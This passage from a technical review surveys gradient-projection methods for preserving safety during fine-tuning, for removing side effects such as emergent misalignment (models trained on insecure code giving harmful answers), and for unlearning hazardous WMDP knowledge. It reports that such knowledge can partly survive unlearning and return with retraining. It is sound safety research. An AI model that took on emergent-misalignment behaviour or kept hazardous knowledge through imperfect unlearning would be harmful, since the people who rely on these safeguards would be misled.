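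Removing the top alignment directions lowered harmfulness and mathematics accuracy together. Removing the same number of random directions lowered harmfulness at about the same rate but accuracy more slowly. A defence that removed the top alignment directions would therefore do worse than one that removed random directions.

The paper plots the removal results as curves and gives the scores after keeping only part of the weight change in tables. The table below shows the effect of keeping a quarter of the directions.

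| Model | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Top quarter kept | Random quarter kept | Harmfulness, before → after fine-tuning | Top quarter kept | Random quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 60% | 53% | 52% | 1.55 → 2.16 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 73% | 63% | 64% | 1.47 → 1.99 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 75% | 75% | 1.30 → 1.96 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
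| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 37% | 20% | 16% | 2.80 → 3.60 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 23% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.08 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The alignment directions do not appear to separate safe from harmful learning. If they did, keeping them should change the accuracy and harmfulness scores in clearly different proportions, and in the same way for every model, but the results in the table differ between models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the top quarter kept 29% of the accuracy gain and 13% of the rise in harmfulness. On Qwen2.5 7B, it kept 14% of the accuracy gain and 38% of the rise in harmfulness.

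As a baseline, the study also removed a random quarter of the directions from the update. On Llama 2 7B, this cut harmfulness from 3.08 to 2.38 and accuracy from 30% to 28%. Removing directions shrinks the update, and a smaller update is a weaker version of the same training, so a safety gain after projection does not show that the method has found the harmful part.

Separate runs on purely harmful data cast doubt on Safe LoRA's assumption, because changes along the alignment directions can evidently be very harmful. In Llama 2 7B, keeping the top half of these directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61, compared with 2.09 for a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful.

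They also looked for safety directions elsewhere, by measuring how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. If safety had its own subspace, the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning and alignment should overlap most, because they change safety in opposite ways. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics fine-tuning. The results were similar in single layers of one model, and in another model whose safety training used DPO. In two Qwen models, projection left MMLU scores stable and refusals of harmless prompts below about 6%, so the lower harmfulness was not due to a general loss of ability or excessive caution.

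One part of the study is weaker because the difference between a base model and its aligned version includes everything the model learned about following instructions, so its overlap with general learning is not surprising. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with base models trained only on safe answers. But this training had a limited effect. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74, so the resulting weight changes are a poor place to look for a safety subspace.

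Other results suggest that safety can be more compact. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient of a single safety example lies in a few directions, and that in Mistral and Qwen models these are nearly the same directions as for a whole batch. However, useful learning can still share those directions. The training method may matter too. When Mou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, the weight changes were nearly perpendicular to the original weights' main directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1, but when they trained all the weights, the similarity was generally above 0.4.

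### Why stepwise projection is a different case

The study limits defences that filter a finished weight change through a fixed linear subspace. SafeGrad differs from these in three ways.

The total weight change from fine-tuning is the sum of thousands of steps and already mixes useful and harmful learning. Filtering it after training deletes whatever the model learned in the removed directions, with no chance to relearn it. If projection is instead applied during training, each step uses a new task gradient, so the model may still learn the same ability in the directions that remain.

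SafeGrad also removes far fewer dimensions from each update. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, deleting 1% of the row directions rules out changes in 10,000 of the million dimensions. SafeGrad removes one dimension from the whole network at each step, and recalculates which one to remove at the next.

Finally, SafeGrad's projection is conflict-only, while the subspace projections also delete any part that would make the model safer.

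The study is evidence against any explanation of SafeGrad's success that relies on a fixed safety subspace, but it does not show that SafeGrad must fail. It also suggests that protecting many directions instead of one gradient would interfere more with learning the fine-tuning task.

### When an unwanted component is cheap to remove

Projection can remove unwanted learning with little harm to the task if that learning is concentrated in a few directions and the task is not. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) give a bound for this case. They study fine-tuning data that teaches a side effect along with the task, such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

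Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and applies an SVD to each adapter's weight change. It stores only the top pair of singular vectors, u for the layer's output and v for its input. It then discards the trained adapters and starts again, this time replacing each gradient G with

G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This is always-on projection against a single fixed direction in each weight matrix. The theory rests on three assumptions:

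- The side effect is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient M is spread roughly evenly over r singular directions.
- The side effect is surprising to the original model, so its gradient is much larger than the task's.

Under the first and third assumptions, the side effect is the dominant direction in the weight change, so the SVD can find it without labels. For example, if the side effect's gradient is 10 times as large as M and r is 25, then, ignoring sampling noise, the product of the cosines between the true and estimated vectors is at least 0.96.

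The second assumption limits the cost. If M has r singular values, all equal to s, its length is s√r. Its component along any single direction uvᵀ is at most s long, so

removed length / length of M ≤ 1/√r

The projection then removes at most 1/r of the average gradient's energy (its squared length). For a task spread over 100 directions (r = 100), the removed component is at most 10% as long as the average gradient and holds at most 1% of its energy, so the task loses at most 1% of its first-order progress. With r = 1, the bound is 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

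The table shows results for three datasets. The first two side effects are the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, leaving out incoherent answers. The third is political lean on unrelated topics, from 0 (left) to 1 (right). It was 0.336 before training. The task scores are the percentage of code with vulnerabilities, how closely answers follow the style of the training data (0 to 5), and the substance of financial advice (0 to 5).

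| Training data | Side effect, plain → GRASP | Task score, plain → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32B model | 4.0% → 0.0% | 93.9 → 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5B model | 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5B model | 0.473 → 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 |

In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP took longer to train than plain fine-tuning. It needed three passes through the data to reach 92.3%, while plain fine-tuning reached 93.9% in about two. The model scored 39.9% before training, and two passes of GRASP raised that to 86.2%, a gain about 14% smaller than plain fine-tuning's. GRASP also needs the initial run that it discards.

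The financial data is little help in judging how much projection hurts task performance, because plain fine-tuning made the advice worse, lowering its score from 1.69 to 0.77. GRASP may have scored higher only because it learned less from the data.

Because the removed direction stays fixed, Adam did little to undo the projection. In the medical model, the removed direction accounted on average for 72% of the length of each weight change after plain fine-tuning and 1.5% after GRASP.

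GRASP requires that the task not dominate the weight change. If it does, the top singular direction belongs to the task and GRASP deletes useful learning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. In the two smaller models, the first was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second. But a simple task with a strong gradient could produce the same gap, so someone still has to inspect what the direction does.

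This result is compatible with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues. GRASP derives its direction from the side effect itself, and nearly every example in the code and medical data carried that side effect. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from alignment, which changes many behaviours at once, and only a fifth of their fine-tuning data was harmful. When harmful examples are a separate minority, they can instead be filtered out before training. GRASP is best suited to data in which every example trains the model in both the task and the side effect, because filtering cannot help there.

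## Unlearning by projection

GRASP removed its side effect with little other damage because the side effect lay mostly along one direction in each weight matrix. Unwanted knowledge is usually harder to separate. When a model processes texts about how to culture a dangerous pathogen, it also uses its knowledge of cells, laboratory methods and ordinary English, all of which must remain after the dangerous knowledge is removed.

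Unlearning by projection takes the forget gradient (the gradient of the loss on the forget set), removes the component that would change the loss on the retain set, and then moves the weights along what remains.

### How shared knowledge limits forgetting

Suppose a network has three weights. The gradients of two retained examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forget gradient is (3, 1, 2). The table shows how fast each loss rises, per unit of learning rate, after different projections. A negative number means the loss falls.

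| Projection | Direction | Forget loss | First retained loss | Second retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Against the average retain gradient | (1, −1, 2) | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Against both retain gradients | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the forget gradient were (3, 1, 0), it would lie in the span of the two retain gradients, and projecting against both would leave zero. To first order, no step could then raise the forget loss without changing at least one retained loss. Projecting against the average would still leave (1, −1, 0), but a step in that direction would raise the first retained example's loss along with the forget loss.

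### Projecting against every retained example

*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) introduces OrthoGrad for models whose training data is mostly unavailable. At each step, OrthoGrad computes a separate gradient for every example in a retain batch and removes the forget gradient's components along all of them. Because the projection is always on, it also removes components that would have lowered the loss on a retain example. OrthoGrad then adds ordinary training on the retain batch. In the image experiments, the retain gradient had four to nine times the weight of the projected forget gradient. The method updates only low-rank adapters.

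The goal of one experiment was to make Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model, stop transcribing one speaker from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed wrongly in new recordings, averaged over five choices of speaker. The methods in the two middle rows use adapters but no retain training.

| Model | Forgotten speaker | Test recordings |
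|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Projection against the average | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| Projection against each example | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |

Projecting against per-example gradients, the stricter version, produced more forgetting and less damage than projecting against the average gradient. Results with the average gradient also varied widely by speaker, with a standard deviation of about 26 points on the test recordings, compared with 0.3 for the per-example version. Shamsian and colleagues stopped each run once the error on the speaker's training recordings reached 75%, so a version that forgot slowly could run for longer.

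Another experiment used OrthoGrad to make a vision transformer forget 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 others as the retain set. The aim was to lower accuracy on the forgotten photographs to 81.06%, the model's original accuracy on unseen ones. OrthoGrad lowered it from 94.26% to 81.04%, and test accuracy fell to 78.22%. GDR-GMA, which projects averaged gradients, lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs to a similar level (80.41%) and took less than half as long as OrthoGrad, but test accuracy fell to 75.47%.

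When the same model had to forget a whole class, OrthoGrad cut accuracy on that class from 98.1% to 0.1%, with a test accuracy of 80.73%. SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set and uses no projection, did slightly better, with 0% accuracy on the class and 80.90% on the test set.

### Measuring angles after Adam's rescaling

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GU, a projection step that works with many existing forgetting losses for language models. GU builds a small set of retain directions from the gradient of a KL loss like SafeGrad's, computed on retained text, and projects the forgetting update only in the last few layers and the output layer. It can also keep components of the update that would lower the retain loss, up to half the length of the part perpendicular to the retain directions.

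GU tries to account for Adam by dividing each gradient by Adam's denominators, projecting, and reversing the division before passing the result to Adam. The final step is then perpendicular to the rescaled retain gradient, but it must be perpendicular to the original retain gradient to leave the retain loss unchanged, as the failure of ONG illustrated.

In the earlier Adam example, the protected gradient was (1, 1), the candidate was (−1, −2), and Adam divided the two entries by 1 and 10. GU's procedure gives a finished update of about (0.01, −0.10). The protected loss still rises at a rate of 0.09, compared with 1.2 without projection. The procedure removes most of the harm here but does not give the exact first-order guarantee that the paper describes.

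Projection with rescaled angles still worked slightly better in practice than ordinary projection. Both were scored on extraction strength, which measures how easily a prompt can draw out the exact facts. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better, was 0.17 with rescaled angles and 0.21 with ordinary ones. On the retain set, where higher is better, it was 0.78 and 0.76, respectively.

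The main test, TOFU, uses question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When the same Llama model had to forget 5% of them, adding GU to a forgetting loss called SimNPO lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.247 to 0.109 and raised it on the retain set from 0.607 to 0.798. In profiling on a smaller model, GU increased running time by at most 3%. Storing one retain direction gave the same forgetting score as storing 32, so in that test the benefit did not depend on protecting many directions.

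### One projection or one for each module

GRU, a 2025 unlearning method for language models, joins the gradients of all parameters into one vector and projects the forgetting gradient when it conflicts with the retain gradient. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* compares this design with its own module-by-module version, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

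With the same forgetting loss, a single projection over all parameters left accuracy at 24.8% on the biology questions and 51.0% on MMLU, while projecting each module separately left 24.5% and 53.0%. For cybersecurity, the single projection left accuracy at 28.1% on the questions and 58.1% on MMLU, while separate projections left 27.0% and 58.5%. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars.

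With NPO, a different forgetting loss, GRU itself left accuracy at 26.2% on biology and 42.1% on MMLU, while the module-by-module version left it at 32.9% and 55.4%. The module-by-module version kept more general ability but also more hazardous knowledge, so neither is clearly better.

The same paper introduces SAGO, which compares the signs of the forgetting and retain gradients one weight at a time. It uses the forgetting gradient where the signs agree and the retain gradient where they disagree, so no weight moves against the retain gradient. For example, it combines a forgetting gradient of (3, −2) and a retain gradient of (1, 4) into (3, 4).

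The next table covers WMDP biology and RWKU, a benchmark in which Llama 3 8B Instruct had to forget 50 famous people. RWKU scores measure overlap with the correct answers. "Neighbours" are subjects closely related to the forgotten people. All methods also included training on a retain set. Plain gradient ascent raises the forget loss without limit, while SimNPO limits how far its objective can raise it.

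| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Forgotten people | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| with module projection | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| with module projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

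Random guessing scores about 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. Without projection, both forgetting losses nearly destroyed the model's general knowledge along with its hazardous knowledge. Projection restored most of the MMLU score and left the WMDP biology score near chance. On RWKU, the model still lost much of the neighbouring knowledge even with projection.

### Reducing the conflict instead of deleting it

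Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, put orthogonality into the loss:

loss on the retain set + β cos²ϑ

where ϑ is the angle between the retain and forget gradients, and β is a small weight. Nothing is missing from the resulting gradient. Instead, training moves the model towards weights at which the two gradients are closer to perpendicular. The extra term involves second derivatives, so each step took between 2.6 and 9.6 times as long as a projection step. A variant, UNO-S, alternates these steps with ones that project the retain gradient against the forget gradient, so that training on retained data does not also reinforce the forgotten data.

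Mandal and Gottwald tested UNO on image generators, measuring image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. They compared UNO with their own version of gradient surgery, the projection step that UNO-S uses.

- A small generator of handwritten digits had to forget the digit 1. UNO cut its share of the output below 2% in 0.055 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for projection. FID rose from 20.7 to 21.8.
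- A generator trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, had to stop producing male faces, originally about 29% of its output. UNO brought the share below 2% in 0.53 seconds, while projection was still at about 4% after all 659 steps. FID rose from 166.3 to 174.3 with UNO.
- A 675-million-parameter ImageNet model had to produce labradors in place of golden retrievers. UNO took 6.4 seconds and projection 7.6, and FID was 11.8 after UNO, compared with 12.7 originally.

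### Several tasks and repeated requests

Someone may want a model to forget an image for one task, such as identifying people, but not for another, such as recognizing actions. In *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the retained data into three parts: other images on other tasks, other images on the forgotten task, and the forgotten images on the tasks to keep. They project the forget gradient against the gradient from each part in turn. As with PCGrad, a later projection can undo an earlier one, so only the last part has a first-order guarantee. They also give each task its own subspace within shared low-rank adapters.

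The method was evaluated on two computer-vision benchmarks with five tasks, using a score that combines incomplete forgetting and lost accuracy. Its score was 30.3% lower than the strongest baseline's when an image had to be removed from every task, and 52.9% lower when the image had to be removed from only some tasks.

Huang and colleagues also derive an alternative to deleting directions. Near the minimum of the retain loss, the least harmful way to raise the forget loss by a fixed amount is to move along the forget gradient divided by the retain loss's curvature. For example, with a forget gradient of (1, 1) and curvatures of 10 and 1, the best direction is (0.1, 1). For the same amount of forgetting, moving in this direction raises the retain loss about a third as much as moving along (1, 1). The average retain gradient is zero at the minimum, so projecting against it would change nothing.

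Deletion requests can also arrive one after another. *FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) handles this case for image classifiers by using two subspaces per layer, one for the features of the classes to forget and one for those to keep. It pushes the forgotten classes' features out of their old subspace and uses gradient projection to protect the remaining classes. After each request, it enlarges the forgotten subspace and removes overlapping directions from the retained one. Unlike GPM's protected subspace, which grows with every task, the retained subspace shrinks, leaving more room for later requests.

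### Does projection weaken forgetting?

To first order, projection reduces the rate at which the forget loss rises by the squared norm of the gradient component it removes. The objection to projection is that it may remove so much of the gradient that the model barely forgets.

Shamsian and colleagues respond that the retain and forget gradients are not highly aligned, because the cosines they measured between them on ImageNet stay away from zero. This does not follow, since a cosine of 0.9 is also far from zero. A cosine with one average gradient can also understate how much per-example projection removes. In the three-weight example, projection removes 57% of the energy when done against the average and 71% when done against both examples.

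Their more informative measurement was on CIFAR-10, where the projected forget gradient kept an average of 24% of its length when the model had to forget a class and 23% when it had to forget random images. The projection therefore removed about 94% to 95% of the gradient's squared length. Matching the original first-order progress would require a learning rate 17 to 19 times as high, which would increase the second-order leak into the retain loss. Chance cannot explain so large a reduction, because a batch of 256 random directions would span only 0.3% of the dimensions in a 100,000-dimensional space.

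Some of that deletion may be appropriate. When the images to forget are chosen at random, they resemble the retained ones, so most of what the model uses to classify them is knowledge it should keep. This argument is weaker when the model has to forget a whole class, yet projection removed almost as much in that case.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the projected update still makes first-order progress on forgetting unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the retain directions. The rate of progress is the squared length of the forget gradient left after projection, which can be tiny. They support the argument with counts of how often GU preserved retained answers and general usefulness, neither of which measures forgetting. In their full results, GU improved forgetting in 38 of 72 combinations of model, loss and forget-set size on TOFU, left it unchanged in 13 and weakened it in 21.

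Projection can severely weaken unlearning, as results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions show. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 44.5% on these questions and 58.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A forgetting loss called WGA reduced both scores to about 25%. With GU's projection added, the model scored 38.2% and 55.0%, so it kept most of its general knowledge but also much of the hazardous knowledge.

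In the asymmetric two-task experiments, forgetting usually looks as strong with projection as without it, partly because the researchers tuned each method to match the others on forgetting before comparing retention. Even so, projection raised the score on forgotten people from 9.0 to 13.3 with SimNPO. During training with projection, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients averaged −0.52 on WMDP's cybersecurity data, which corresponds to removing at least 27% of the energy. This conflict is far stronger than the one Yi and colleagues found between safety and harmful fine-tuning data, where the cosine was −0.05 to −0.16.

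Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the gradients do not need to be exactly perpendicular. On ImageNet, the cosine between them started at about 0.8, fell during the first three steps and then levelled off, while forgetting continued. This is evidence that a model can move to weights where forgetting and retention conflict less. But UNO deletes nothing from its gradient, so the result doesn't measure how much forgetting a method loses when it deletes the shared part.

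The measurements rule out the strongest version of the objection, that projection generally prevents forgetting. However, the CIFAR-10 and WMDP results are good evidence that forgetting can be slower or incomplete under projection.

### Abilities missing from the retain set

Projection protects only what the retain gradients represent, and Zhou and colleagues list the need for representative retain data as a limitation of their method. To test a mismatch, Shamsian and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then made it forget random CIFAR-10 images while using ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes as the retain set. Test accuracy fell from 81.97% to 68.41%. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as the retain set, it fell to 73.35% at nearly the same level of forgetting. Using all the remaining training images gave 73.34%, so in this case the match between the data sets mattered more than the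 amount of data.

The RWKU results support the same conclusion. The retain set contained Wikipedia passages about 50 other famous people, while the retention test covered neighbours of the forgotten ones. Even the best method in the table reduced the retention score from 85.1 to 56.9. On WMDP, general text from Wikipedia preserved MMLU scores much better, but MMLU averages many subjects and could hide a larger loss in biology.

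Unlearning can also cause damage that a headline score doesn't measure. After UNO removed male faces from the CelebA generator, the remaining faces had broader smiles and the women wore more eye make-up. In the ImageNet experiment, which used only two dog breeds for training, pictures of other classes changed noticeably but stayed recognizable as their own class.

A broader retain set would protect more abilities but leave fewer directions for forgetting. For example, adding microbiology texts to the WMDP retain set could protect the knowledge that the hazardous answers depend on.

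### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

By design, projection leaves the shared part of the unwanted knowledge in place. In the three-weight example, only the third weight changes, so whatever the first two contributed to performance on the forgotten data remains. Further training might then quickly restore the rest.

Mandal and Gottwald tested this by retraining their unlearned generators for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had never been trained on the forgotten data. The table shows how much of the forgotten class returned, as a multiple of what the comparison model learned.

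| Method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Projection | 0.29 | 1.33 |

The value above 1 for male faces suggests that the model retained some knowledge of them. The digit results look better, but a model returned to its state without the data should score about 1. Values near 0.3 may mean that unlearning made the digit harder to relearn, which is different from erasing it. Each value comes from one run and 128 generated images.

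Retraining can expose leftover knowledge in classifiers too. Feng and colleagues froze the internal layers of models treated with earlier unlearning methods and retrained only the final classification layer, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. They describe FG-OrIU's forgetting as irreversible, but retraining only the final layer cannot establish that, because someone with access to the weights can retrain the internal layers too.

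The evidence is thinnest for language models. The TOFU, WMDP and RWKU scores above all come from models tested right after unlearning, so they don't measure how much hazardous or private knowledge a short round of fine-tuning would bring back.

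## Testing whether projection improved the trade-off

Papers that propose projection usually assume that less gradient conflict during training leads to a better finished model. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?*, tested this assumption directly. They studied models that both interpret and generate images, because several recent designs for such models aim to reduce conflict.

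### An audit of 63 training runs

Auditing a full-size model would take dozens of expensive training runs, so Jiang and colleagues built a synthetic substitute with 3.2 million weights. Its images are grids of 25 cells in eight colours. In the generation task, the model reads a description of six to eight rectangles and fills in the grid. In the understanding task, it answers questions about a grid, such as how many cells have a given colour. Both tasks use all of the model's weights. The joint score is the average of the two accuracies, and repeated tests of the same model gave almost identical results.

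They combined seven training methods, three mixtures of the two tasks and three random seeds into 63 configurations. Every 50 steps, they measured the conflict between the two gradients on a fixed batch of examples. The table gives averages at the end of training. The conflict rate is the share of the network's eight parameter groups in which the cosine between the gradients was negative.

| Method | Understanding | Generation | Joint score | Cosine | Conflict rate |
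|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.630 | 0.998 | 0.814 | 0.001 | 0.417 |
| Loss weights based on text length | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.614 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| GradNorm (adaptive loss weights) | 0.633 | 0.996 | 0.815 | 0.002 | 0.514 |
| PCGrad | 0.641 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| CAGrad (conflict-averse descent) | 0.636 | 0.999 | 0.818 | −0.003 | 0.708 |
| MGDA (shortest weighted average) | 0.389 | 1.000 | 0.694 | 0.123 | 0.208 |
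| SOAP (rescaled gradients) | 0.543 | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.002 | 0.389 |

MGDA had the least conflict but the third-lowest score. It takes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which lies close to the much shorter generation gradient, so the model learned little about understanding. Models trained with SOAP failed to learn generation in all nine runs, yet their conflict figures were similar to those of the plain sum.

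PCGrad scored 0.006 higher than plain addition, but scores varied by about 0.037 between seeds, so two averages of nine runs would typically differ by about 0.017 by chance. The individual runs give a slight hint in favour of gradient methods. Only three of the 63 were unbeaten on both tasks at once, two using PCGrad and one using CAGrad.

### Whether early conflict predicts the result

Conflict is most useful as a warning if it predicts the outcome early, so Jiang and colleagues compared measurements from about a quarter of the way through training with the final joint score. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and 0 when there is no relationship. They summarize the strongest correlation for any directional measure (one based on the angle between the gradients) as 0.145 in absolute value, with an interval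 that includes zero. However, their detailed results contain a stronger correlation, −0.198, for the average size of the negative cosines. Its 95% interval (−0.463 to 0.079) also includes zero. The correlation for removed energy was 0.052.

These results rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. With 63 runs, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.36.

Measurements taken at the end of training correlated more strongly with the score, but unexpectedly, more conflict was associated with a better score. The correlation was −0.32 for the cosine, 0.34 for the conflict rate and 0.37 for removed energy. Jiang and colleagues call the signs of these correlations inconsistent, but the cosine's sign differs because a higher cosine means less conflict. Differences between methods probably explain much of this association, since MGDA had little conflict and a poor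 score, while PCGrad and CAGrad had frequent conflict and good scores.

Ordinary training loss was a much better guide to the joint score. The correlation between them was −0.93 at the end of training and −0.42 a quarter of the way through. Effective rank, which measures how many directions the model's internal features spread over, reached a correlation of 0.70 with the joint score, but both were measured at the same checkpoint, so this does not show that effective rank can forecast the result.

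### Removing the conflict

Jiang and colleagues also tested removing the conflict, because a correlation cannot show what would happen without it. They projected the generation gradient against the understanding gradient at five strengths, from no projection to full projection. Full projection lowered the joint score by 0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between seeds. The understanding score fell by 0.004 and the generation score rose by 0.001.

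This experiment had very little conflict to remove. Before projection, the negative cosines averaged only −0.005, and at a cosine of −0.005, projection removes 0.0025% of the gradient's energy. A change that small could hardly affect the model. The result is good evidence that projection is unnecessary when gradients are almost perpendicular, but it has little bearing on language-model unlearning, where the average cosine on one dataset was −0.52.

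Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 6.7 million weights and again found only weak correlations, but they caution that the numbers may not carry over to full-size models. Another limitation is that about three-quarters of the 63 runs mastered generation, so the differences among those runs came mostly from understanding. They conclude that researchers should show that a conflict measure predicts the outcome before using it as a target, not that conflict-reducing methods are useless.

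The audit does not show how PCGrad compares with a well-tuned weighted sum, because all runs used the same learning rate and none used loss weights tuned for the best result.

### The case for weighted sums

Two studies from 2022 made that comparison for several kinds of joint training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialized optimizers, including PCGrad, with minimizing the plain sum of the losses on three image benchmarks and two sets of simulated robot tasks. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum once training on the sum included standard aids such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping.

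The robot tasks included the 50 on which the original PCGrad paper reported a large advantage over joint training. Kurin and colleagues believe the joint-training baseline in that paper was weak because it did not put the rewards from different tasks on a common scale. When they normalized the rewards and stored more past experience, joint training with the plain sum performed about as well as PCGrad. One run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

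Their analysis also shows why the two approaches can be so similar. Like A-GEM's update, PCGrad's is a weighted sum of the original gradients with weights that change at each step. In the worked example, with a = (3, 4) and b = (1, −2), its update is

(a + b) + (b + 0.2a) = 1.2a + 2b = (5.6, 0.8)

Fixed weights in the ratio 3 to 5 would give the same direction at that point. Projection can offer more than fixed weights only if the best ratio changes during training.

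Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tracked these weights in models that translated English into two languages and found that they barely moved in most runs. The researchers also used ordinary training with each language making up between 10% and 90% of the mixture, and plotted the best results for each mixture. These results traced an approximate Pareto front, the set of results in which neither task can improve without the other getting worse. For French with Chinese, the specialized methods' results were all on this front, and the results for French with German were similar. For French with Romanian, ordinary training with a 30/70 mixture gave better test results on both languages than any specialized method.

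Xin and colleagues found two further problems with published comparisons:

- Learning rates. Researchers often try only three widely spaced values. Shifting such a grid changed the best result by 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore appear better because its grid happened to contain a good value.
- Computation. Separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. At about the same speed, ordinary training could use a model four times as deep, which improved the trade-off at every mixture.

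A full sweep also takes a lot of compute. Each front required 54 training runs, one for each combination of nine mixtures and six learning rates. Someone who can do only one run might still prefer a method that adjusts its own weights.

Neither study tested safety training or unlearning in language models. Their comparison also requires data for both objectives throughout training, but methods such as GPM do not.

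### What later work has answered

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave the strongest theoretical reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They proved that, in linear networks too small to fit every task, weighted sums generally cannot reach the whole Pareto front. In their three-task example, the balanced solution lies in a dip between several surfaces, and any choice of weights leads away from the dip to a solution that favours some of the tasks. In their experiments on a real dataset, specialized optimizers also reached balanced solutions that weighted sums did not.

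This reply is weaker when there are only two objectives. In the same linear model, a network too small for two tasks has only one hidden unit. Up to a constant, its performance on the tasks is ⟨y₁, s⟩² and ⟨y₂, s⟩², where y₁ and y₂ are the best possible predictions and s is a learned direction of length 1. As s rotates, these two values trace an ellipse, which has no dips, so each point on the Pareto front can be reached by some weighted sum. Deep nonlinear networks can have dips even with two objectives, but the theorem does not show how often that happens.

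In more recent work on language models, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that changing the reward weights during training gave better trade-offs than fixed weights across several reinforcement-learning algorithms and model families. The gains were limited for two 8-billion-parameter models in which shorter answers always meant lower accuracy. The methods still use weighted sums, so the results support adaptive weights but are not evidence for deleting part of a gradient.

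*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives more direct support to conflict correction. It applies CAGrad to preference training and limits the size of the correction to keep training stable. On summarization and safety alignment, this gave Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models a better trade-off than existing methods that train without a reward model did. This makes it plausible that conflict correction can help language models, although beating existing methods is weaker evidence than beating a full sweep of weights and learning rates would be.

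A related problem arises when a model learns from several phrasings of the same instruction. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that for 57% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Shuffling all the phrasings together still gave the highest accuracy of any data arrangement on three of four models. Sadrieh's alternative chooses a direction for each weight by majority and ignores the gradients that disagree. On the two small models, it roughly halved the variation in each example's score between phrasings. It lowered accuracy on one and gave the best accuracy on the other. It showed no such advantage on the two larger models, which used low-rank adapters.

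This result agrees with the 2022 critique on average accuracy, but also shows that resolving conflicts can improve something an average does not measure. It does not test PCGrad, because the average cosine between phrasings was 0.54 and even the least aligned pair had a positive cosine, so PCGrad would have had little or nothing to correct.

### Whether projection matters only early in training

Another possibility is that projection helps briefly and then becomes unnecessary. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues this for a video model with two objectives. Image pairs teach the model to reproduce a particular subject, and ordinary videos preserve its ability to generate movement. Each step trains on one objective, chosen at random, with images used 80% of the time.

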